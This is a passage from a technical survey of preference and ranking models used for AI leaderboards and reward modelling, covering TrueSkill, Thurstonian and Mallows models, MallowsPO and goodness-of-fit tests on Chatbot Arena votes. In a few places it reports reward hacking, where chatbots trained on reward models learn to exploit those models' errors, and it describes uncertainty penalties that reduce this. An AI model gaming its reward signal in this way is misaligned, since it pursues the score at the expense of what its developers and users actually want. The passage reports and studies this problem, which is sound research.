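A new player starts with μ = 25 and σ = 8.33, and β is 4.17. If two new players meet and draws are impossible, the winner's mean rises to 29.2, the loser's falls to 20.8, and both standard deviations drop to 7.2. If both players' skills had instead been well known, with σ = 1 and equal means, the same result would have moved each mean by only about 0.13. Elo uses a fixed step size, so it cannot adjust its updates to how uncertain each player's skill is.

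TrueSkill treats a result as a draw when two performances differ by less than a set margin. For a game with eight players, it uses the seven differences between neighbours in the finishing order. If nobody draws, each difference must be positive, which cuts off part of its bell curve. TrueSkill replaces the truncated curve with a normal curve that has the same mean and variance, then passes the resulting corrections along the order until they stop changing. This approximation avoids the seven-dimensional integral, and in the experiments it took at most twice as long as a simple Elo update.

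Herbrich and colleagues tested TrueSkill and Elo on thousands of games of Halo 2. In eight-player games, TrueSkill predicted the wrong order for 30.8% of pairs, compared with 32.1% for Elo. In one-on-one games, the error rates were 32.4% for TrueSkill and 33.2% for Elo. TrueSkill did slightly worse than Elo in games between small teams. The Elo version in this test also used normal noise, so the results support tracking uncertainty, but they are not evidence for either a normal or a logistic curve.

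Xbox displayed μ − 3σ as a player's skill, so only players who were both good and well tested reached the top of the leaderboard. New players start at zero on this scale, and the winner in the example above would move up to about 7.6. A similar problem arises on a chatbot leaderboard when a new system has only a few votes.

### Reward models that predict a variance

A Thurstonian reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a mean reward and a variance. In the simplest version, the probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 is Φ((m1 − m2)/√(s1² + s2²)), where m1 and m2 are the predicted means and s1 and s2 are the predicted standard deviations. This is Thurstone's Case III with a neural network supplying the parameters. The standard Bradley-Terry reward model can represent a split vote only by giving the two responses similar scores. A Thurstonian model can also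 represent it by predicting a high variance, so a response can have a high mean reward even when people disagree about it.

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) combines normal and logistic noise in a model called PURM. PURM predicts a normal distribution of rewards for each response, draws a reward from each distribution, and puts the difference through the logistic function. It averages the results over many draws to get the probability that one response is preferred. If the mean rewards differ by 2, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model predicts an 88% chance that the response with the higher mean is preferred. If the difference also has a standard deviation of 2, PURM predicts about 77%.

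*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui et al., 2025) used the same loss to train a model that scores generated images. Trained on about 1.5 million pairs, the model predicted human choices with 76.9% accuracy on the paper's own test set, HPDv3, compared with 65.3% for the previous version, HPSv2. Most of this gain came from changes other than the loss, since the same network trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss reached 76.3%.

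The next table shows accuracy with the same base network when only the treatment of the reward changes. The last two rows come from *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), which tested the simplest version, with Φ.

| Source | Test set | Bradley-Terry | Predicted variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | HPDv3 (images) | 76.3% | 76.9% |
| Ma and colleagues | PickScore (images) | 70.6% | 72.8% |
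| Ma and colleagues | HPDv2 (images) | 85.3% | 85.4% |
| Ma and colleagues | ImageReward (images) | 66.1% | 66.8% |
| Sun, Cheng and colleagues | RewardBench (text) | 82.9% | 84.2% |
| Fang and colleagues, trained on MultiPref | RewardBench (text) | 71.7% | 73.2% |
| Fang and colleagues, trained on HelpSteer3 | RewardBench (text) | 79.4% | 78.7% |

Most of the gains are about a percentage point or less, and one is negative. Averaging the scores of five Bradley-Terry models reached 84.8%, slightly better than PURM, but took five times as much computation. The HPSv3 results may understate the benefit, because Ma and colleagues trained only on pairs where annotators' agreement exceeded 95%, apart from pairs taken from Midjourney users' own choices. The training data therefore contained little disagreement for the variance to model.

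*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) keeps Thurstone's random scores but does not assume they follow a bell curve. Its model assigns a probability to each rating on a fixed scale, so it can represent a response that some people rate very high and others very low. The chance that one response wins is a sum over pairs of ratings. A version with 32 billion parameters averaged 74.2% on four benchmarks, against 68.6% for a Bradley-Terry model with 27 billion. The two started from different language models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the method. The Bradley-Terry model also did better on two of the four benchmarks, PPE-P (68.3% against 63.9%) and PPE-C (66.7% against 66.1%).

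A predicted variance may be more useful in training a chatbot than in predicting votes. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from each reward reduces what a chatbot can gain by exploiting the reward model's errors. In experiments by Sun, Cheng and colleagues, a chatbot trained on Bradley-Terry rewards reached its best win rate at around 600 steps and then got worse. With PURM and a penalty, the chatbot kept improving for longer and reached a higher peak. The penalty used the overlap between a response's reward distribution and those of other responses, because the standard deviation alone was a poor measure of uncertainty.

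This benefit does not require Thurstonian noise. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing such methods, keeps the Bradley-Terry formula and adds upper and lower confidence bounds to each reward. These bounds describe the reward model's uncertainty due to limited data, whereas Thurstone's variance describes variation in judgments that would remain even with unlimited data.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a penalty for uncertainty in normally distributed rewards. For a reward with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a cautious trainer should use μ − σ²/(2β), where β is the parameter that keeps the chatbot close to its reference model. This makes the arbitrary unit of a Thurstonian scale a practical problem. If β = 0.5, the penalty is σ², so a response with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 gets an adjusted reward of 1.00, and one with mean 1.2 and standard deviation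 0.3 gets 1.11. Halving the means and standard deviations leaves every predicted vote unchanged, but the adjusted rewards become 0.75 and 0.58, so the first response now scores higher. PURM's logistic noise fixes the unit in principle, but only weakly, because the logistic and normal curves are so similar.

Fang and colleagues solve this problem with two extra labels per response, which record whether it clears a low bar and a high bar. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1, and a response has an 84% chance of clearing the low bar and a 50% chance of clearing the high one. Its score must then have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the chance of clearing the low bar were 69% instead, the mean would still be 1 but the standard deviation would be 2. With these labels, accuracy on RewardBench rose to 78.4–82.1% for the models trained on MultiPref and 79.9–83.8% for those trained on HelpSteer3.

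The labels came from another reward model or from a language model acting as judge, and the Bradley-Terry models in the comparison did not receive them. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra information about quality and not from the variance. In reinforcement learning, the models with the extra labels gave stable results, while the chatbot trained on the plain normal model soon began to exploit that model's errors. Fang and colleagues also used the models with the extra labels to choose the best of several responses. The models chose better when they ranked responses by a low quantile of the predicted reward, which penalises uncertainty.

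## The case for Mallows models

The arbitrary unit that complicates Thurstonian rewards cannot arise in a Mallows model, because the model has no latent scores. It has a central order of the items and a dispersion parameter, φ, between 0 and 1. The further a ranking lies from the central order, the rarer it is:

P(ranking) = φ^distance ÷ Z.

The normalising constant Z makes the probabilities of all the rankings add up to 1. The usual distance is the Kendall distance, which is the number of pairs of items that two rankings put in opposite order. Each pair reversed relative to the central order therefore multiplies a ranking's probability by φ. Almost everyone reports the central order when φ is near 0, and every ranking is equally likely when φ is 1.

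### The running example under Kendall distance

The two observed shares of 2/3 suggest the central order A, B, C. Two neighbours in the central order keep that order with probability 1/(1 + φ), which equals 2/3 only when φ is 1/2. The ranking A, B, C reverses no pairs, so its weight is 1, and each reversed pair halves the weight. The weights of the six possible rankings add up to Z = 2.625.

| Ranking, best first | Pairs reversed | Mallows, φ = 1/2 | Plackett-Luce |
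|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 8/21, or 0.381 | 0.381 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 4/21, or 0.190 | 0.190 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 4/21, or 0.190 | 0.229 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 2/21, or 0.095 | 0.057 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 2/21, or 0.095 | 0.095 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 1/21, or 0.048 | 0.048 |

A finishes above C in the first three rankings, so the model predicts that people will prefer A to C with probability 16/21, or 0.762. Its probabilities differ from those under Plackett-Luce only for rankings that start with B.

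Like Plackett-Luce, a Mallows model can build a ranking by repeated selection. *Choosing to Rank* (2018) traces this result to Michael Fligner and Joseph Verducci. At each step, the remaining item that stands highest in the central order has weight 1, the next has weight φ, the next φ², and so on. If the central order is A, B, C and φ is 1/2, the first-step weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/4, equivalent to Plackett-Luce weights of 4, 2 and 1. Once B is chosen, A and C become neighbours, so the odds of choosing A over C drop from 4:1 to 2:1 under Mallows, while they stay at 4:1 under Plackett-Luce.

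For two items d places apart in the central order, the higher one wins with probability

(d + 1)/(1 − φ^(d+1)) − d/(1 − φ^d).

*Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) credits Colin Mallows with working out these pairwise probabilities in 1957. When φ is 1/2, the formula gives 0.667 for neighbours, 0.762 for items two places apart, 0.838 for three places and 0.986 for eight. Plackett-Luce with odds of 2 to 1 between neighbours gives 0.889 for three places and 0.996 for eight. Errors become rarer with distance under both models, but more slowly under Mallows.

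Reversals become rarer as items get further apart in the central ranking because a ranking cannot contain a cycle, even though the formula penalizes reversing A and C no more than reversing A and B. Mallows arrived at his model by simplifying the Babington Smith model, in which a judge compares every pair and starts again if the results form a cycle. Suppose the central ranking is A, B, C and the judge gets each pair right two times in three. In 27 attempts, we would expect 18 to put A above C and 18 to put A above B. Six attempts would be cycles. In four of these A beats B but loses to C, and in the other two A beats C but loses to B. Discarding the cycles leaves 21 rankings, with A above C in 16 and A above B in 14.

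### Sampling by repeated insertion

Repeated insertion is a fast way to draw rankings from the model, and it also shows where Z comes from. The procedure takes the items in their central order and inserts them one by one into a list, as Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy (2024) explain in *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives*. The central order puts each new item at the bottom of the list, so placing it k positions higher reverses k pairs, and that position has weight φ^k.

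In the running example, the list starts with only A. B goes below A with probability 2/3 and above A with probability 1/3. C then goes to the bottom with probability 4/7, to the middle with probability 2/7 and to the top with probability 1/7. The probability of the ranking A, B, C is therefore 2/3 × 4/7, or 8/21, as in the table.

Later insertions never change the order of the items already on the list, so the exponents add up to the Kendall distance. The denominators multiply to give the normalising constant:

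Z = (1 + φ) × (1 + φ + φ²) × … × (1 + φ + … + φ^(n−1)).

For nine responses, this is a product of eight factors instead of a sum over 362,880 rankings. But Vitelli, Sørensen and colleagues (2014), in *Probabilistic preference learning with the Mallows rank model*, point out that computing Z is NP-hard for two natural alternative distances, the sum of absolute differences in each item's position and the sum of squared differences. They approximate Z by sampling, so that an analyst can choose a distance that suits the data even when Z is hard to compute exactly.

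### Finding the central order

Suppose N people rank the same responses. The likelihood of their rankings is φ^(total distance) ÷ Z^N, where the total distance is the sum of the distances from each person's ranking to the central order. Z does not depend on the central order, and φ is less than 1, so the most likely central order has the smallest total distance, whatever the value of φ. In voting theory this is the Kemeny order, which John Kemeny proposed in 1959 as a way to combine rankings. Estimating φ is then easy, because the best value makes the expected distance equal to the average observed distance.

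Finding the Kemeny order is difficult when majorities form cycles. If three people submit the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Any order must contradict at least one of these majorities. Here the three submitted rankings tie for best, each with a total distance of 4. With many items, the cycles overlap, and the analyst has to choose which majorities to contradict so that the total distance is as small as possible. This is known in computer science as the feedback arc set problem.

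John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick showed in 1989 that finding the Kemeny order is NP-hard in general. By 2001, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues had shown that it is NP-hard even with four rankings, but the case of three rankings stayed open for 25 years. Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, showed that this case is NP-hard too, with a proof that the language model GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found in about four hours, building on its earlier proof for five rankings. A computer has since checked the proof in the proof language Lean. Madarasi (2026) independently proved the same result in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*.

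These results concern the worst case, and the problem is easy when people mostly agree. Madarasi notes that if more than two-thirds of the rankings agree on each pair, the majorities cannot form a cycle, and following them gives the Kemeny order directly. The three-person example shows that exactly two-thirds is not enough.

Finding the central order is also manageable when the list is short. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) fits a Mallows model to 15,000 rankings of five language models by trying all 120 possible central orders. Refitting the model to 1,000 random resamples of the data gave the same central order every time. For longer lists, analysts can approximate the central order. *Methods for Ordinal Peer Grading* (2014), which uses a Mallows model to combine students' rankings of each other's work, describes a simple method that repeatedly picks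 the item with the highest wins minus losses against the items not yet placed.

A single best order does not show how certain the estimate is. Vitelli and colleagues therefore use a Bayesian method that samples many plausible central orders. An analyst can use these samples to estimate, for example, the probability that an item belongs in the top five. The method also accepts partial rankings and pairwise comparisons.

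### Mallows-RMJ

The Kendall version is awkward when people choose from varying subsets of the responses, because the probability that someone picks a given response is a sum over every ranking that places it first among those shown. Feng and Tang (2022), in *On A Mallows-type Model For (Ranked) Choices*, avoid this sum by using a different distance between rankings.

Feng and Tang's distance, the reverse major index, depends only on adjacent items in a person's ranking. If the item in position i ranks below the item in position i + 1 in the central order, the distance increases by n − i, where n is the number of items. For example, suppose the central order is A, B, C, D and someone reports D, B, A, C. D is wrongly ahead of B in the first position, which adds 3, and B is wrongly ahead of A in the second, which adds 2, for a total of 5. The Kendall distance between the same two rankings is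 4. Mistakes near the top count for more, which Feng and Tang consider reasonable for human preferences.

With this distance, the choice probabilities have a simple closed form. If M items are on display, the probability of choosing the one that stands i-th among them in the central order is

φ^(i−1) ÷ (1 + φ + … + φ^(M−1)).

When two items are shown, the better one wins with probability 1/(1 + φ), no matter how far apart they are in the central order. If φ is 1/2, A beats C only 2/3 of the time, just as often as it beats B.

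The central order is also easier to estimate from choices. The most likely order is the one that places the fewest displayed items above the items people chose. Finding it is still a feedback arc set problem, but standard software can handle fairly large cases. Feng and Tang used data from 5,000 people who each listed their ten favourites among 100 kinds of sushi. Setting up the problem took about 21 minutes, and getting within 2% of the best possible solution took less than five more.

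Mallows-RMJ has simple choice probabilities, but it makes some strange rankings likely. In the running example, it gives B, C, A a probability of 0.190 and B, A, C only 0.095, although B, C, A contradicts the central order on two pairs and B, A, C on only one. A judge who has picked B is twice as likely to pick C next as to pick A, even though A is the best response. This makes Mallows-RMJ more believable as a model of single choices than of full rankings.

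The table below completes the running example. All four models reproduce the observed shares of 2/3 for A against B and for B against C.

| Model | How it extends the two shares to A against C | Probability that A beats C |
|---|---|---|
| Thurstonian, Case V | Adds the two gaps in latent score and applies a normal curve | 0.806 |
| Plackett-Luce | Multiplies the odds, 2 to 1 and 2 to 1 | 0.800 |
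| Mallows, Kendall distance | Counts two places in the central order | 0.762 |
| Mallows-RMJ | Uses the same error rate for every pair | 0.667 |

### Order without a scale

A latent-score model has to treat the gaps between items as quantities that add up. If people prefer A to B and B to C by the same margin, then A must be twice as far above C as above B. But people may well agree that one joke is funnier than another even if no such quantity underlies their judgments. A Mallows model uses only the order of the items, so replacing a measure of quality with its square root or logarithm doesn't affect it. This is the best argument for the model when the outputs have no natural scale.

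Tang and Feng argue that relying on order alone also protects Mallows-RMJ against misspecification and noisy labels. It might do so because its error rate is fixed. If φ is 1/2, the log loss for a vote for the worse response is only 0.693 higher than for a vote for the better one, for every pair. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the loss from a mistaken label keeps growing with the gap in scores and reaches about 5 when the gap is 5. A few careless votes between very unequal responses can therefore change the scores substantially.

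The dispersion parameter, φ, is also easy to interpret. It measures how much people agree, separately from what they agree on, whereas a Bradley-Terry model expresses both through the gaps between its scores. φ should be close to 0 when people rank answers to a factual question, and may be close to 1 when they rank poems.

However, values of φ are hard to compare across lists of different lengths. When φ is 1/2, a ranking of three responses reverses 30% of the pairs on average, a ranking of nine reverses 17%, and a ranking of 100 reverses about 2%. Boehmer and colleagues warn that many experiments overlook this. They recommend fixing the expected share of reversed pairs rather than φ, and find that this version fits real rankings better as the number of items changes.

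Having a single parameter is also the model's main weakness, because it forces every pair of neighbours in the central order to have the same error rate. Suppose people preferred A to B two times in three but B to C nine times in ten. The first share requires φ to be 1/2 and the second requires 1/9, so no Mallows model of these three items with the central order A, B, C can fit both. Plackett-Luce fits both with weights of 18, 9 and 1. This restriction is serious because leaderboards often contain both near-ties and wide gaps.

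The Kendall version still relies partly on a scale, because places in the central order act as scores. If a fourth response is added between B and C, A and C become three places apart, and the predicted share for A over C rises from 0.762 to 0.838, though neither response has changed. Mallows-RMJ avoids this because its pairwise rule ignores the number of places between responses.

Generalised Mallows models, introduced by Fligner and Verducci, use a separate φ for each step of the repeated selection instead of a single error rate. This suits judges who choose the best response carefully and order the rest in a hurry. With φ = 0.3 for the first choice and 0.8 for the second, A beats B 76% of the time and B beats C 62% of the time. The extra parameters apply to positions in the ranking, not to particular items, so these models still cannot represent one response dividing people more than another.

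### MallowsPO and dispersion by prompt

*MallowsPO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) adds the dispersion parameter to direct preference optimization (DPO) and gives each prompt x its own value, φ(x), because people agree more on some prompts than on others. For example, nearly everyone agrees on the answer to 1 + 1, but people disagree about which American city is the best to live in.

Their first version uses a Mallows model whose distance is the sum of squared differences in position. Mallows showed that this distance goes with a logistic rule for comparing pairs, in which the better response wins with probability σ(−2 log φ(x) × places apart). Chen and colleagues treat a response's reward as minus its position in the central order. The rest of the derivation is the same as for ordinary DPO, and the loss for a comparison becomes

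loss = −log σ(w(x) × β × difference in log ratios), where w(x) = −2 log φ(x).

MallowsPO uses the same log ratios as DPO, log(new probability ÷ reference probability), and differs only in the weight w(x), which equals 1 when φ(x) is about 0.61. In the earlier example where DPO predicts a 53% chance that a person prefers the first response, MallowsPO predicts 65% for a prompt with φ(x) = 0.1 and 51% for one with φ(x) = 0.9. At the start of training, when both log ratios are zero, each comparison affects the language model in proportion to its weight, so prompts with more agreement have a larger effect.

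This is mathematically the same as giving each prompt its own β. For any one prompt, the model is still Bradley-Terry, with a steeper or flatter logistic curve. The rewards are real numbers rather than ranks, so the size of the gap between two responses matters again. The method therefore keeps Mallows's measure of agreement but, unlike a Mallows model, depends on a scale of quality.

A second version uses the pairwise formula for Kendall distance as its link function. That formula was made for gaps of a whole number of places. When the gap can be any real number, the curve jumps at zero, from 0.443 to 0.557 for φ = 1/2. Chen and colleagues propose two smooth approximations, one of which is a logistic curve that agrees with the formula for neighbouring items. In the running example, this curve gives a probability of 0.80 that A beats C, the same as Plackett-Luce. Tang and Feng's training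 method for Mallows-RMJ also uses a logistic curve to replace a step. The exact loss depends only on whether a pair is in the right order, so it provides no useful gradient for training.

Estimating φ(x) properly would take many people's judgments of responses to the same prompt, which preference datasets seldom contain. Chen and colleagues instead use the entropy of the language model's predictions, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). They average the entropy along the preferred and rejected responses, divide by its maximum, and take the negative natural logarithm. An entropy at 20% of the maximum gives 1.61, and one at 50% gives 0.69. They then rescale these values so that the average weight across the dataset is 1, so a weight shows only how a prompt compares with the others.

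Almost all the weights fell between 0.8 and 1.2 for IMDB film reviews, but they varied more in Anthropic's dataset of conversations with an assistant. A question about the capital of Kentucky received a high weight, and a question about how to get over a fear received a low one. These examples are plausible, but entropy measures how many ways the language model might continue, not how much people disagree about the results. There are many good ways to reuse old magazines, for instance, but people may still agree that one list of ideas is better than another. Entropy can also be low for a question that divides people.

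Chen and colleagues tested the estimate on artificial rankings drawn from a Mallows model, and it tracked the true dispersion closely. They did not compare it with repeated human judgments of the same prompt, so the estimated weights are weak evidence about human disagreement, even if they prove useful in training.

They seem to help somewhat. On conversations and on questions from two other datasets, GPT-4 preferred the responses of MallowsPO models to those of DPO models in 51% to 61% of comparisons. On the IMDB task, where the weights barely varied, the first version performed about as well as DPO, as expected if the benefit comes from varying the weights. But the Kendall version did better than both, and it also beat DPO in a small artificial problem with no prompts and a single fixed φ, so at least part of its advantage must come from the shape of the link function. Chen and colleagues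 leave open how much the dispersion weights contribute and how to estimate them more accurately.

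## Whether the noise is logistic or normal, and equal and independent across systems

In the running example, the Plackett-Luce model predicts that people will prefer A to C 80.0% of the time, and Thurstone's Case V predicts 80.6%. For pairwise votes, the models differ only in their link functions, one logistic and the other normal, and it is very hard to tell from votes which curve fits better. Both models also assume that every system's answers are equally noisy and that the noise on one system is unrelated to the noise on another, and these assumptions matter more than the choice of link function.

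### How close the two curves are

The logistic and normal curves look different on the same axes mainly because their units differ. If an analyst multiplies each gap z on a Thurstonian scale by 1.702 before applying the logistic function, σ(1.702z) stays within 0.0095 of Φ(z) for every gap. The curves cross at 50% and again at about 89%. The logistic curve is slightly higher between these points and lower above 89%, because its heavier tails give the weaker system a larger chance of winning when the gap is large.

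Suppose an analyst already knows the exact gap between two systems, so that each curve makes a definite prediction. Let p be the logistic prediction and q the normal one. The analyst accepts a 5% risk of rejecting the logistic curve if it is true, and wants an 80% chance of rejecting it if the normal curve is true. The number of votes needed is about

(1.96 × √(p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(q(1 − q)))² ÷ (p − q)².

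| Normal prediction | Logistic prediction | Votes needed on this pair |
|---|---|---|
| 59.9% | 60.5% | 51,000 |
| 71.6% | 72.5% | 17,500 |
| 84.1% | 84.6% | 52,000 |
| 97.9% | 97.0% | 2,300 |
| 99.4% | 98.6% | 1,400 |

The curves differ most at shares of about 72% and 97%, where it takes roughly 20,000 and 2,000 votes, respectively, to tell them apart. Lopsided pairs need fewer votes because wins for the weaker system are rare, so a rise from 2.1% to 3.0% is easy to notice. Near 50% and 89%, where the curves cross, no realistic number of votes would distinguish them. In the running example, the analyst would need about 41,000 votes on A against C, even if the other two shares were known to be exactly 2/3. The pairs in the Arena data that Ameli and colleagues used averaged about 400 votes.

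Pooling many pairs gives more votes, but then the analyst has to estimate the scores too, and the fitted scores partly compensate for the error in the curve. The error also has little effect on predictions. For a pair with a true share of about 72%, using the wrong curve raises the expected log loss by about 0.0002.

Careless voting makes it hard to tell the logistic and normal curves apart on lopsided pairs. If the normal curve gives the stronger system a 97.9% chance of winning and 2% of voters click at random, that system wins 97.0% of the votes, which is what the logistic curve predicts. Ameli and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that the logistic curve's heavier tails fit real data better. Even where they do, the heavy tails could come from a few inattentive voters.

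### Learning the curve from the data

An analyst can also use a curve between the logistic and the normal, because Hal Stern proposed a family that contains the logistic curve and approaches the normal one. In his model, two players score points at random, each at a constant rate, and the first to reach s points wins. If s is 1, the chance of winning follows the logistic curve. As s grows, the curve gets steeper and, once the gaps are rescaled, approaches the normal curve. With s = 2, the prediction for A against C is 80.3%, about midway between the logistic and normal predictions.

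*Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) goes further and estimates the whole curve from the data. The method first fits scores with an ordinary link function such as the logistic. It then holds the scores fixed and finds the best curve that never falls as the score gap grows. Where a larger gap goes with a lower observed share, the method averages those shares, which leaves a flat stretch in the curve. It then refits the scores using the new curve and repeats both steps.

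When the curve is learned, fitting the scores is no longer a concave problem, so the program can stop at a solution that is not the best one. The learned curve can also give an outcome a probability of exactly zero, which makes the log loss infinite if that outcome happens. Its flat stretches at 50% are arguably an advantage, since they allow two systems to be treated as tied when there are too few data to separate them. Yamasaki found that a learned curve could improve both predictions and rankings in tests on football, baseball and tennis results, but the tests did not include judgments of AI outputs. Since the logistic and normal curves are so close, a learned curve would help with those judgments only if the true curve were quite different from both.

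### Testing whether any set of scores fits

One score per system can also be too simple, whatever the link function. With five systems, four independent gaps between scores have to account for ten pairwise shares, and with 21 systems, 20 gaps have to account for 210. Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, use the excess of shares over gaps to test whether a given link function could have produced a set of votes under any scores.

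The test begins by splitting each pair's votes into two halves. The analyst fits the scores to the first half by maximum likelihood, then uses the second half to measure the squared distance between the fitted probabilities and the true ones. The true probabilities are unknown, and the observed shares are noisy, so simply squaring the difference between fitted and observed shares would make even a perfect model look wrong. If the first system wins Z of a pair's k test votes and the model predicts a probability of F, Makur and Singh instead use

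Z(Z − 1)/(k(k − 1)) − 2F × Z/k + F².

On average this equals the squared distance between F and the true probability. Suppose the model predicts 60% and the first system wins seven votes out of ten. The squared difference is 0.01, but with ten votes, chance alone produces a squared difference of about 0.023. The formula subtracts the second from the first and gives −0.013, so the pair counts slightly in the model's favour. The test statistic, T, is the sum of these values over all pairs.

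To decide how large T must be to count against the model, the analyst simulates data for which the model is true. Makur and Singh drew random scores, generated as many votes per pair as in the real data, computed T, and repeated this 400 times. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the simulated values, so T should exceed it about 5% of the time when the model is true.

Makur and Singh applied the test to Chatbot Arena votes on the systems that appeared most often, in sets of 5 to 21. They used at most 200 votes per pair and repeated the test with many random splits. Both the Bradley-Terry model and Case V did well for small sets, where only about 10% of splits exceeded the threshold. With 21 systems, about 60% did. They suggest that groups of about nine systems are small enough to model accurately. All the splits reuse the same votes, so the 60% is neither a count of independent failures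 nor the probability that the model is false.

The test becomes more sensitive as systems are added, so the failure at 21 systems does not necessarily mean that the models fit large sets worse. Makur and Singh work out how small a discrepancy any test could reliably detect. They define discrepancy as the root-mean-square gap between the true probabilities and those of the closest model, and call detection reliable if the worst-case rates of false alarms and misses sum to at most one half. When every pair of n systems has k votes, the smallest detectable discrepancy shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk), and no test can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Halving it therefore takes four times as many votes per pair or four times as many systems.

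The theory is less complete when each system is compared with only a few others. For comparisons that form a single ring, Makur and Singh show that their test can detect discrepancies of order 1/√(nk) and that no test can detect discrepancies smaller than order 1/(n√k). They leave open whether any test can detect discrepancies between those two sizes. Part of the difficulty is that votes can be inconsistent with a score model only around a loop of comparisons, and a ring contains just one loop.

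Their simulations suggest a threshold for T of about 0.75n/k when every pair has been compared. With 200 votes for each pair in each order, that threshold corresponds to a typical gap of about 3 percentage points for 5 systems and 1.4 points for 21. A model that is wrong by 2 points for every pair would therefore usually pass with 5 systems and fail with 21. Swapping the normal curve for the logistic one changes a probability by less than 1 point, so that choice is unlikely to explain the failure.

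Position bias is a more plausible cause. The test counts votes where system X's answer came first separately from votes where system Y's did, but a model with one score per system predicts the same share for X in both orders. If the scores are otherwise perfect but an answer gains 2 points from appearing first, T rises by 0.17 for 21 systems, about twice the threshold of 0.08. For 5 systems it rises by 0.008, less than half the threshold of 0.019. A small, constant preference for the first answer would therefore produce the pattern in the Arena results even if the scores and the curve were correct.

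Home advantage in sports is similar to position bias. In *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, Makur and Singh (2024) applied an earlier version of the test to one-day international cricket matches between eight national teams from 1999 to 2017, treating home and away matches separately. The Bradley-Terry model failed the test for most of the periods they tried, which they attribute partly to home advantage. They also describe how to remove this effect by pooling each pair's home and away results and randomly reassigning them between the two. The same step would remove position bias from chatbot votes, and any remaining misfit would need another explanation, such as circular preferences.

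Changes over time can also make the models fit poorly. Makur and Singh found that both models were consistent with NBA results over shorter spans of seasons but not over longer ones, where a single score describes a team poorly. A fixed version of a chatbot does not change in this way, but its judges and the prompts they write may.

### Unequal and correlated noise

Ameli and colleagues tested the assumptions about noise by fitting 30 models to their Arena votes on 129 systems. The next table compares three models that ignore ties. The last one lets noise correlate across systems through three shared factors. The error is the typical difference between the predicted and actual numbers of wins for a pair, with more weight on pairs that have more votes. For the held-out column, Ameli and colleagues fitted each model to 90% of the data and predicted the rest.

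| Noise | Parameters | Error on the data used for fitting | Error on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal and independent | 129 | 35.1 | 30.0 |
| Unequal but independent | 258 | 31.5 | 30.3 |
| Unequal and correlated | 645 | 17.3 | 30.4 |

The two error columns cover different data, so errors can be compared only within a column. Correlated noise halves the error on the data used for fitting but doesn't improve the held-out error. It also worsens a second measure of held-out fit, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the observed and predicted shares, from 0.0174 to 0.0206. When ties count as half a win for each side, correlated noise lowers the held-out error slightly, from 27.4 to 27.1, but raises the divergence from 0.0146 to 0.0155.

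Information criteria do not settle the question either. Allowing correlated noise lowers the log loss on the fitted votes from 0.6351 to 0.6342, which reduces −2 ln L by about 2,000 over about 1.09 million decisive votes. The Akaike criterion's penalty for the 516 extra parameters is about 1,000, so it favours correlated noise. The Bayesian criterion's penalty is about 7,200, so it favours the plain model.

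The choice of statistical model makes little difference to the leaderboard. Ameli and colleagues compared the rankings from all 30 models using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, and found values between 0.96 and 1. A correlation of 0.96 means that two rankings order about 2% of pairs differently, or about 165 of the 8,256 pairs among 129 systems. The differences were larger among the lower-ranked systems.

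All 30 models use a logistic curve, including those with Thurstonian covariances. The comparison therefore says nothing about normal noise.

A model with 516 extra parameters may fail to predict new votes even if correlations are real, because it has to discover from the votes alone which systems resemble each other. Bakshi and colleagues avoided this problem by using what is publicly known about how the systems are related. Before looking at any votes, they labelled each pair as two versions of one model, two sizes from one generation, other models from one company, or unrelated. They then added one multiplier for each kind of related pair:

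log odds that i beats j = multiplier × (score of i − score of j).

Unrelated pairs have a multiplier of 1, and related systems that share some of their noise should have a higher one. Bakshi and colleagues estimated the multipliers below using 1.14 million decisive votes from 2023 and 2024. The last column gives the correlation each multiplier implies if the noise of unrelated systems is uncorrelated.

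| Pair | Multiplier | 95% interval | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 | 0.47 |
| Sizes from one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 | 0.37 |
| Other models from one company | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 | 0.20 |

For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, although their results against other systems imply only 60.3%. A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted share from 55% to 57%, or from 70% to 76%. Ignoring correlated noise can therefore shift a prediction by several points, whereas choosing the wrong curve shifts it by less than one point.

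This is the best evidence that noise is not independent across systems. The multipliers stayed above 1 when Bakshi and colleagues changed how they treated ties, restricted the prompts, or gave each system a separate score every week. Votes from 2025 also gave multipliers above 1 (1.24, 1.15 and 1.17), but there were far fewer votes and the effect was less certain. Similar wording in two systems' answers also predicted more decisive votes, which fits the idea that near-copies share most of their quirks.

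The votes cannot establish whether shared noise arises within each vote or because some voters like a style that a whole family of systems has in common. The practical gain from correcting for it is also modest. On held-out votes, plain scores put the odds between related systems about 9% too close to even, and the correction roughly halved this error. When Bakshi and colleagues applied the same correction to newly released systems without refitting it, the improvement in head-to-head odds was too small for their test to confirm. Still, a developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the old one should look at direct votes between them, because leaderboard scores are most likely to understate the difference between related systems.

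### Modelling ties

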